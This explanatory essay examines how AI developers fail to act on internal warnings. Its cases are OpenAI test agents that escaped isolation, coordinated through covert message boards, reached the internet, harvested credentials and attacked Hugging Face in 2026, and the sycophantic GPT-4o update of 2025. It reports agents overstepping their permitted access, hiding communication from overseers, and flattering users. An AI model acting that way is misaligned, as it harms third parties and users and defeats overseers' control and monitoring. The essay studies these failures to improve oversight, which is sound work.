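# How AI developers fail to know about their own systems, and what they disclose of their evaluation results

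## How an organisation can fail to know about its own systems

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models and sells them, uses them, or both. The largest, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ thousands of people, and no one person knows everything the company has found out about a given model. Some of that knowledge is recorded in test results or security logs, and some is known only to an engineer who saw something odd and meant to look into it. This is usually harmless, but not when the people deciding whether to release a model or keep it running lack a fact that a colleague knows.

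Organisational ignorance means that the people who make an organisation's decisions lack knowledge that someone in it has or could readily obtain. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the thinking about it concerns space shuttles, banks and drug regulators.

### When does a company know something?

Inside an AI developer, the training teams build the model and see how its behaviour changes from one version to the next. Evaluators run evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Security responders see break-ins, stolen passwords and strange network traffic, whether a person or a model caused them. Product managers see complaints and usage figures. Lawyers know which facts would trigger a duty to report or would help someone suing the developer. Safety reviewers use what the other teams send them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Executives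 rely mostly on summaries to make decisions, and the board of directors relies mostly on condensed versions of those summaries to oversee the executives.

Ordinary speech doesn't settle which of these people has to know something before the company knows it. *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality* (Goldman, 2004) quotes Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, who said after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that the FBI "didn't know what it did know". The remark is easy to understand, but it is a contradiction unless "know" has two meanings.

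Philosophers disagree about whether a group's knowledge is just the knowledge of its members (the summative view) or can be something more (the non-summative view). The standard example of the non-summative view is a naval ship whose radar crew each hold one piece of the navigational picture. Nobody aboard knows exactly where the ship is, yet it steers correctly. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) defends a strong version of this view, on which a group can know something that none of its members is even aware of. The paper responds to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who holds that some of the group's "operative members" must have the belief themselves. In a corporation, those would be the directors.

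Lackey's best case against the strong version involves three police officers. One knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another, who lives next door to the family, knows that the boy left home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third has seen a child in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man in the next neighbourhood. Because no officer has more than one of these facts, none of them intervenes, and it seems wrong to say that the police department knew where the boy was.

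Hiller and Randall agree that the department did not know, but their reason is that it had no way to put the three facts together. If a central computer had collated the officers' reports and printed a notice, then on their view the department would have known, even if the clerk who carried the notice never read it.

Lackey's standard is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a notice that nobody has read will not stop a launch. But Hiller and Randall are right about where to look for the fault. Each of the three officers was diligent enough, so an auditor would have to examine how the department combines reports rather than interview the officers about their diligence.

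### Three weak signals

The missing boy example can also be put in numbers. An invented firm, Larkfield, is about to release a model. Based on past experience, the odds that the model has a serious fault are 1 to 100. Then three teams each notice something different. An evaluator gets a strange test score, a security responder sees an unexplained network request, and a product manager receives a small cluster of odd complaints. In this example, each signal is eight times as likely if the fault is real as it is if there is no fault.

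Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, tells each team to multiply the starting odds by eight:

- One signal: 1/100 × 8 = 8 to 100, a probability of about 7 percent.
- Two signals: 1/100 × 8 × 8 = 64 to 100, about 39 percent.
- Three signals: 1/100 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 100, about 84 percent.

Each of the three teams sees only its own signal and correctly concludes that the model is probably fine, but someone who saw all three signals would conclude that it is probably broken. The problem gets worse if the teams report their conclusions instead of their evidence, because an executive who hears "probably fine" three times may well feel safer than before anyone looked.

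Goldman discusses a similar problem in law, the discursive paradox. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. Two judges find that the contract was valid and two find a breach, but only one finds both. A vote on liability therefore fails, although separate votes on the two premises would have established it. The group's conclusion depends on whether its members pool their judgments on each premise or on liability itself. Experiments in which each member of a group holds different clues have also shown that people are bad at pooling information.

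The 84 percent figure assumes that, whether or not the fault exists, one team seeing its signal doesn't change the chance that another team will see theirs. If all three signals trace back to the same corrupted log file, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 7 percent. If the later signals partly overlap with the first, so that each multiplies the odds by two instead of eight, the odds are 32 to 100 and the probability is about 24 percent. Larkfield therefore can't just count warnings. Somebody has to know where each one came from, which takes contact with the teams and more than a dashboard.

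### Four routes to ignorance

Knowledge can fail to arrive in four ways, and each has a Larkfield example.

1. **Nobody looks for the fact.** Larkfield never tests whether its model can get around network restrictions, because the test takes two weeks and the launch is in one.
2. **Somebody finds it and does not pass it on.** An evaluator watches the model delete a log file during a test, repairs the test and tells no one.
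3. **It reaches the right people, who do not recognise it or act on it.** The evaluator's warning arrives at the release meeting on a slide headed "minor issues", and the meeting approves the release.
4. **People inside know it and withhold it from outsiders.** Larkfield publishes the four safety tests that its model passed and leaves out the one it failed.

In the last example, customers, regulators and the public are uninformed, but the company's leaders may know everything. This is also selective disclosure, which means sharing some results and withholding others, so that the recipient gets a distorted picture without being told anything false.

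Such a list naturally makes readers suspect deliberate wrongdoing, and sometimes they are right. But the best-known study of a failure like the one in the release meeting concluded that there was none, although its author had initially suspected it.

### Accident, strategy or fear

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and its crew of seven died. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather endangered the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping between booster segments. They advised against launching below 53°F, but the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers under pressure from NASA.

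The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had followed its own procedures quite faithfully, though she had expected to find managers breaking rules. She called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a rule or an expected result because no disaster has followed yet. The shuttle's O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. *System Effects*, a chapter Vaughan wrote after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, explains why this failed to alarm the engineers. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. In other cases the damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Eventually damage was so frequent that it looked like the machine's normal behaviour, and every safe landing strengthened that belief.

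But NASA also had people whose job was to catch this, and a four-tier Flight Readiness Review that was adversarial by design and open to all. Vaughan attributes the review's failure to structural secrecy, "the way that organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness" from those responsible for oversight. Division of labour, hierarchy and specialised language can hide information without anyone intending it. Everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and nobody concealed it, but the upper tiers could not see how bad it was because they depended on the project groups below them for the engineering analysis. Each tier started from the previous tier's assessment, and the review ended up ratifying the risk. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals.

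This ought to bother anyone who thinks the remedy for ignorance is another review meeting. NASA had a better one than most companies do.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Their most telling example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that caused it to fail. Kroll and colleagues see the same habits among AI developers, who they say treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, send awkward findings through legal and public relations staff, and give safety reviewers no veto. This is plausible, but they give much more evidence about banks and reactors than about the inside of AI companies.

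Strategic ignorance, as it applies to a company, means avoiding or limiting knowledge because having it would bring liability, cost or a duty to act. Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex whose analysis starts from the people who gain from ignorance, defined it more broadly in an interview with New Humanist, as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. McGoey's *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012) examined the US Food and Drug Administration's licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic with links to liver failure. In drug regulation, she argues, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to claim that they knew the least. The tactics include simply refusing to ask the right questions (University of Essex, *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong*, 2019), so they need not involve hiding a document.

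The usual rules of corporate liability give companies a motive to limit what their employees know. *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, a law review article, points out that a company becomes easier to prosecute as its individual employees learn more. But the article also supports Vaughan, because it notes that knowledge scatters in large firms simply because of their size, and that they have to work to prevent this.

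A third explanation is that employees know about problems and keep quiet, which can happen even when the organisation's structure is clear and no executive is scheming. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter account, traces it to managers who fear negative feedback and who believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are out for themselves, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Staff pick up on this, compare notes, and conclude, often on thin evidence (a colleague dissented and then missed a promotion), that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Top managers then hear nothing and mistake the silence for consensus. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers that Morrison and Milliken cite, only 29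 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

These accounts overlap considerably on the facts but differ on intent. Vaughan considers the launch a mistake, not misconduct, and Columbia Magazine quotes her as saying that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". She faults the presidential commission on the accident for calling the problem a "communication failure" and blaming middle managers, which left the structure unaddressed. Morrison and Milliken hold managers responsible for the climate they create, but say managers often don't realise they are creating it. McGoey is the readiest to blame, and argues that power includes the ability to make not knowing look respectable.

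Each position has a weakness. If the organisation produced the mistake, it becomes hard to say that anybody in particular did wrong, a worry Robert Allinson raises in the title of his review of Vaughan's book, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*. Engineers did advise against the launch. Vaughan replies that they lacked the data to persuade managers who had seen the shuttle return every time. McGoey's position is hard to support with evidence. She concedes that the most successful cases of strategic ignorance are never detected, so a perfect strategy and an innocent muddle can leave identical records.

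*Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) argues that the choice between strategy and accident is too stark. It describes wilful ignorance as a matter of degree, shifting and often ambivalent. People tell themselves that it isn't their job, or that asking would be bad for their career, and they half know what they are avoiding. This account seems more realistic than one based purely on strategy or accident. It also makes blame a matter of degree, which makes rules harder to write.

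The remedies differ too. If Vaughan is right about a case, punishing the managers will accomplish little, because their successors will get the same reports from the same people. If McGoey's explanation fits better, someone will keep inconvenient information out of any new reporting line, so adding one won't help much.

### What someone should have known

Epistemic accountability means being answerable for what one knew, what one should have found out, and whom one told. The second of these is the most difficult. Lackey gives the example of a person who receives an envelope, has good reason to open it, and doesn't. That person lacks the knowledge but is still at fault. American law has an equivalent, the "ostrich instruction", under which deliberately avoiding knowledge of one's own illegal acts is no defence. McGoey cites the convictions of executives at the energy company Enron as an example,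 but considers them fairly isolated.

Some US courts have gone further with companies. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a corporation knows the sum of what its employees know, even when no employee knows all of it. The doctrine is usually traced to a 1987 appeal by the Bank of New England, which raised, among other issues, whether a bank could be criminally liable merely for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. The court rejected the appeal. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* quotes its reasoning that "corporations compartmentalize knowledge" and that the aggregate is the corporation's own. Applied to Larkfield, the doctrine would mean that the company knew of all three signals on the day the third one came in. The doctrine appears only "sporadically in the case law", according to the law firm Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*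 (2026).

Part of the difficulty is that most jobs don't come with a list of what the holder ought to know. Alvesson and colleagues note that doctors, lawyers and accountants are partial exceptions, because they have professional codes and can lose their licences. AI evaluators are not licensed in this way.

Much ignorance is reasonable. An executive who read every test log would have time for nothing else. Alvesson and colleagues call some wilful ignorance inevitable and even beneficial, but admit that the useful kind is hard to tell from the harmful kind. Secrecy can also protect people. A list of unrepaired security holes would help an attacker, so few employees should see it. Users tell chatbots about their medical and legal troubles, and staff should not read those conversations just to be well informed.

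Security and privacy justify withholding the details of a problem from a company's board, but not hiding that the problem exists. A director does not need the code that exploits a security hole, but does need to know that the hole exists, how bad it is and how long it has been open. Similarly, if a private conversation reveals a dangerous fault in a model, staff can report the fault to the board without naming the user.

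An organisation can also miss risks because many people don't know which ones are theirs to find out about. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, meaning systems that use software tools and take actions with some autonomy. The developers were much more alert to whatever might stop their product from working than to wider harms such as lost jobs. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that lay in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their responsibility. One had found that another team's tool introduced a vulnerability. That team did not consider it a priority, so the developer's own team had to look for a workaround. In another case, the cybersecurity team flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder".

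These are self-reports from a single company, and a laboratory training the most capable models may divide its knowledge differently. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, though, because Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on such risks. Even among them, nine said the field was too new for established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities, and that they had to rely on their own judgement. One blamed a shortage of senior people who had built agents before: "there's no one ready to take the responsibility."

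## Warning signs at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, that its own agents were responsible. People inside the company had already seen parts of the problem. One team noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, almost eight weeks before OpenAI found out about the break-in, and security responders investigated its effects in late June and again in early July.

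Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and a companion post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both describe the agents' actions in detail but hardly describe the staff's. They refer to the people who matter most as "an internal team", "responders" and "on-call response staff". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. He is right, and the gap is serious, because OpenAI's account gives its staff's decisions but rarely the reasons for them.

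### Late May: a team sees the agents communicating

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone and had cut many of them off from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on an internal server, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The server was meant to supply agents with software packages, but other agents found such notes and added their own, turning it into what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May some agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

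The first human sighting came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The technical report covers this in one sentence. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say how seriously the team took the matter or whom it told. Testing continued, and the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed.

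Most likely, somebody found the fact and did not pass it on, in which case OpenAI needs to require staff to report such facts and make it safe to do so. But the team may have reported it to a person or a queue where nobody read it. OpenAI would then need somebody whose job is to receive such reports.

The research model that later led the attack was trained while its agents could use the message board and the open internet. OpenAI found afterwards that severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose during one training run behind that model. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. If the May sighting had reached someone with the power to stop a training run, OpenAI might have ended up with a different model, as well as an earlier warning.

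### 27 June: on-call staff let the test run

A month later, on 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about systematic probing of the research network. Responders traced the probing to an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call response staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

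Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". The responders had the facts largely right, so "missed" is unfair to them. They either failed to see what the facts meant or saw it and thought it tolerable. In terms of the four routes, the information reached people who could have acted on it but did not.

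OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but a plausible one is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so hacking is what it is supposed to produce. A responder who has seen a few security alerts from it will be quick to assume that a new one is just a normal result of the test. The shuttle engineers Vaughan studied did something similar when they attributed O-ring damage to special circumstances.

That explanation covers the probing of the network but not the message board, because OpenAI had not given these agents permission to pool their work across separate tests. The board also made ExploitGym scores much less meaningful, since a score should reflect what the model itself can do, and hundreds of other agents may have supplied the answer. So even someone with no interest in safety, who only wanted an accurate score, had a reason to stop the run.

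The word "advised" suggests that someone other than the on-call staff could have overruled them, but the report doesn't say who that was or whether that person heard about the alert.

### 5 July: responders repair the server

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident. This time they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had blocked the known weaknesses, brought a rebuilt server online and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

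This was a quick and competent response to a break-in. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. But OpenAI now says that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

Responders had found the message board eight days earlier and understood what the agents were using it for. Their finding seems to have got lost within the security response itself, somewhere between the people on call and the people in charge, rather than between a research team and a security team, whose different jobs and vocabularies can easily cause such a loss.

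OpenAI's responders put their facts together on 27 June, unlike Lackey's police officers, who each had one fact about the missing boy and never combined them. The result still didn't reach anyone more senior, probably partly because of the advice to let the test run. Once staff have judged that an alert needs no action, they have little reason to tell a senior person about it, and whatever they learned tends to stay in the closed file.

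The leaders therefore saw only a compromised server, and they fixed it. If they had known that agents in separate tests had been sharing techniques for weeks, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would try again. The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had built a new message board by that afternoon.

OpenAI's leaders did not recognise what kind of incident they had because a fact their own staff had found never reached them.

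### 11 to 20 July: the attack and the discovery

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while nobody was watching them. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. The company ran this software on many training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

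OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, which was sensible because they would have hidden what the model could do. But that reason doesn't justify leaving out a monitor, because one that only observes and reports doesn't change the model's score. According to the report, the monitor was missing because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents and paid less attention to research workloads.

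Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to action came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the package server. Responders classed it as unexpected model behaviour and linked it to ExploitGym, but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. They began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

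On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and the routine request to revoke the credentials allowed the two companies to connect their findings.

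OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. It was slower to acknowledge an earlier incident, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed that incident only after Reuters had published the story. The failures before 20 July were different, because OpenAI had not yet made the connection and so could not withhold it.

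### The emails to executives

A New York Times investigation makes it harder to explain all this as an accident of organisation, of the sort Vaughan described at NASA. Business Standard's version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

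If this is accurate, executives received a warning about the missing monitors, replied to it and left the gap open. As a result, nobody was in a position to collect the information the monitors would have provided.

The Times reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is more than hearsay, but the employees spoke anonymously and the technical report doesn't mention the emails. Large companies receive many warnings, and newspapers print the ones that come true. Still, these employees warned specifically about the monitoring of models under test, and that monitoring turned out to be missing.

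Yang Liang (2026), in a Chinese-language summary of the investigation for the news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. The summary also cites OpenAI staff who said that its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions. Pointing to these channels does little to answer the two employees' concerns, because they did reach the executives and, by their account, the schedule took priority.

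This is closer to the half-deliberate not-knowing that Alvesson and colleagues describe than to strategic ignorance in McGoey's sense. The executives reportedly gave speed as their reason, and nothing suggests that they preferred not to know what the monitors would find.

### What OpenAI changed

IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts one reading of the affair in its title, and OpenAI partly shares it. The companion post concedes that weaknesses in how the company responded to early warning signs, and in how it escalated them, contributed to the incident. OpenAI is therefore adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions, to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol has four parts:

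- **Severity triggers.** A framework will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, and the response that each level of severity requires. The examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs.
- **An escalation procedure.** It will cover misbehaviour that automated monitors detect and misbehaviour that employees notice.
- **Named teams.** OpenAI will specify which safety, security and other teams must take part in a response.
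- **Decision rights.** OpenAI will settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

Under new alerting rules that accompany the protocol, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, the company was still building a system to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

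The change most relevant to 27 June is that a severe alert now stops the test unless somebody can show that the alert is false. On that day the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The list of triggers also helps because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which is what the responders found. The person on call would no longer have to judge how serious it was.

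The alert of 27 June was accurate, but it came from a hacking test, where hacking is expected, so a responder might still dismiss such an alert as a false positive. That risk will depend largely on how OpenAI words the severity levels.

The plan would help less with the other two early signals. Employees' observations are now supposed to go to the right place, but an employee must first recognise that an odd note on a server, like the one in late May, should be escalated. The 5 July restart would now need approval from somebody with clear authority. That person would have needed to know what responders had found on 27 June, but the published plan does not require whoever approves a restart to review earlier alerts about the same system.

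### Would the newer monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running at the time, it would have "paged our security team more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible, though limited. The agents often stated plainly in their reasoning what they were doing. One wrote that they were attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope". A monitor that reads such text should be able to flag it. OpenAI now requires monitoring on all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. This requirement closes the gap that the two employees had reportedly complained about.

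But OpenAI also explains that it used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at catching this type of behaviour. It then tested the monitor on the same incident, so the result can't show how well the monitor would do on misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

The report also gives no false alarm rate. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs after the incident, and even a monitor that wrongly flags only one run in 10,000 produces 100 false alarms per million runs. Staff who receive too many alerts start to dismiss them, and managers who lose too many tests to automatic shutdowns will ask for a higher alarm threshold.

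The larger difficulty is that people at OpenAI already had warnings, and had them much earlier than the monitor would have provided one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* puts the objection bluntly: the company "knew in late May" that models in testing were reaching the open internet. Whether "the company" knew depends on which of the meanings of group knowledge one prefers. An internal team certainly knew. The dates can be set against the start of the breach on 11 July:

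| Warning | Days before the breach |
|---|---|
| An internal team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | about 46 |
| Responders trace a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board | 14 |
| Responders find that someone has taken control of the server | 6 |
| The newer monitoring pages security, by OpenAI's estimate | more than 1 |

The hypothetical page would have been the last warning in the series, but it would have gone straight to security staff and shown them what the agents intended to do. It might well have prevented the attack if staff had also been following the new rule, which requires them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Without that rule, the page would have been one more alert from a hacking test, and such an alert had not been enough on 27 June.

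### How much is hindsight?

Readers of the timeline know which alerts mattered, but the people at OpenAI saw those alerts mixed in with others. The report doesn't give the number of alerts the security staff handled in those weeks or the number they closed as harmless. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the advice of 27 June was unusually lax or the same advice those people had correctly given about many earlier alerts.

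Some of the decisions are easier to excuse than others. Few people in May 2026 would have guessed that notes on a package server were the beginning of an organised attack on another company. But nobody needed hindsight to see that the agents' internet access was a problem, because OpenAI had forbidden it and a team had watched them use it. The restart on 7 July was reasonable given what the leaders knew, but why they didn't know more needs explaining.

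OpenAI seems undecided about whether it should have responded earlier. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the corresponding sentence in the companion post uses "should", which concedes that OpenAI failed in a duty rather than only missing an opportunity. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the incident about two days before both documents appeared, which gave it a reason to word them carefully.

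The new protocol relies on employees to report what monitors overlook, and events since August may have made that harder. By 1 October OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company accused all three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the firings to the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The three wrote in a joint letter that the firings and the talk around them were making current employees "afraid to speak". OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Most of its employees probably can't either, and Morrison and Milliken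 found that staff need very little evidence to conclude that speaking up is dangerous.

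## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts set against good metrics

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that some of its own testers had doubts about. The people responsible for the launch knew this but went ahead because the test results were good. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what would please them rather than what was accurate or good for them. When a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the plan had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI found that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

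OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that testers had raised doubts and that the company had launched the update anyway. Companies seldom invent facts that make them look worse, so the admission is probably true. Most of the internal detail comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

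### How the flattery got in

OpenAI shapes a model's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, the training system scores the answers using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that score well. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations.

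OpenAI thought each of these changes looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, engineers could have tested each change carefully and still missed the problem, so catching it depended heavily on the checks of the finished model.

### Four checks before release

OpenAI first checked the update with offline evaluations, which involve no users. These cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things, and the results generally looked good.

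OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the model at length, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". These testers know the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and they judge partly by taste. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly measured whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, along with how it handled high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. The update passed the safety evaluations, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was among the handful of candidates that scored best on intelligence and safety.

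The last check was an A/B test. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Staff called the winning candidate HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's manner, but hadn't made that research part of its launch process.

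### What the testers noticed

The two sources differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users too lavishly. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

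Both versions can be true, since a team can discuss flattery at length on Slack while the formal record of the test notes only that the tone seems wrong. In that case, the warning that reached the decision-makers left out the most useful word, "sycophantic", which names a fault that the Model Spec explicitly discourages. "Slightly off" could mean almost anything.

The Model Behavior team was also unlikely to be too cautious, because it had spent years making ChatGPT warmer. Its members now thought the warmth had gone too far.

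### Why the good numbers prevailed

OpenAI describes the decision as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". As the word "only" shows, the flags carried less weight than the test results. An A/B result comes with a number and a comparison with the previous version, while a tester who says that the model feels off usually can't say how often it misbehaves or whether the old version was any better. A manager who delays the launch has to defend that choice to colleagues who have favourable figures, but one who approves it can point to those figures if something goes wrong. The shuttle engineers had the same difficulty in 1986, when by Vaughan's account they lacked the data to persuade their managers.

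Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, had introduced systematic measurement of how often people used the product. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, so an update that raised it was attractive for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

The A/B test had a worse flaw. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of evidence that OpenAI had used to train the model and that had caused the problem. High ratings were therefore weak evidence that the training had done no harm, just as Larkfield's three warnings were little stronger evidence than one if they all came from the same corrupted log file.

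Later research supports this suspicion. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published an experiment with 2,405 participants in *Science* in March 2026. According to Lee's Korean summary, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), people who had one conversation with a flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the model more and wanted to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 percent. A company that judges a chatbot by whether people come back will therefore tend to count flattery as an improvement.

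Because OpenAI had no metric for flattery, it also had no record of how flattering successive versions had been, though it could look up their coding scores. When it withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

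The consequences are hard to measure. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. Nobody knows how many would have happened with a less flattering model.

Concerns backed by numbers can also be set aside. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea lapsed for months. The criticism was reasonable,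 since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more. But OpenAI put less effort into examining what its A/B test left out, perhaps because it welcomed the result.

### A missing test and an overruled concern

In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it overruled the testers who noticed the problem without such a test. These two mistakes need different remedies.

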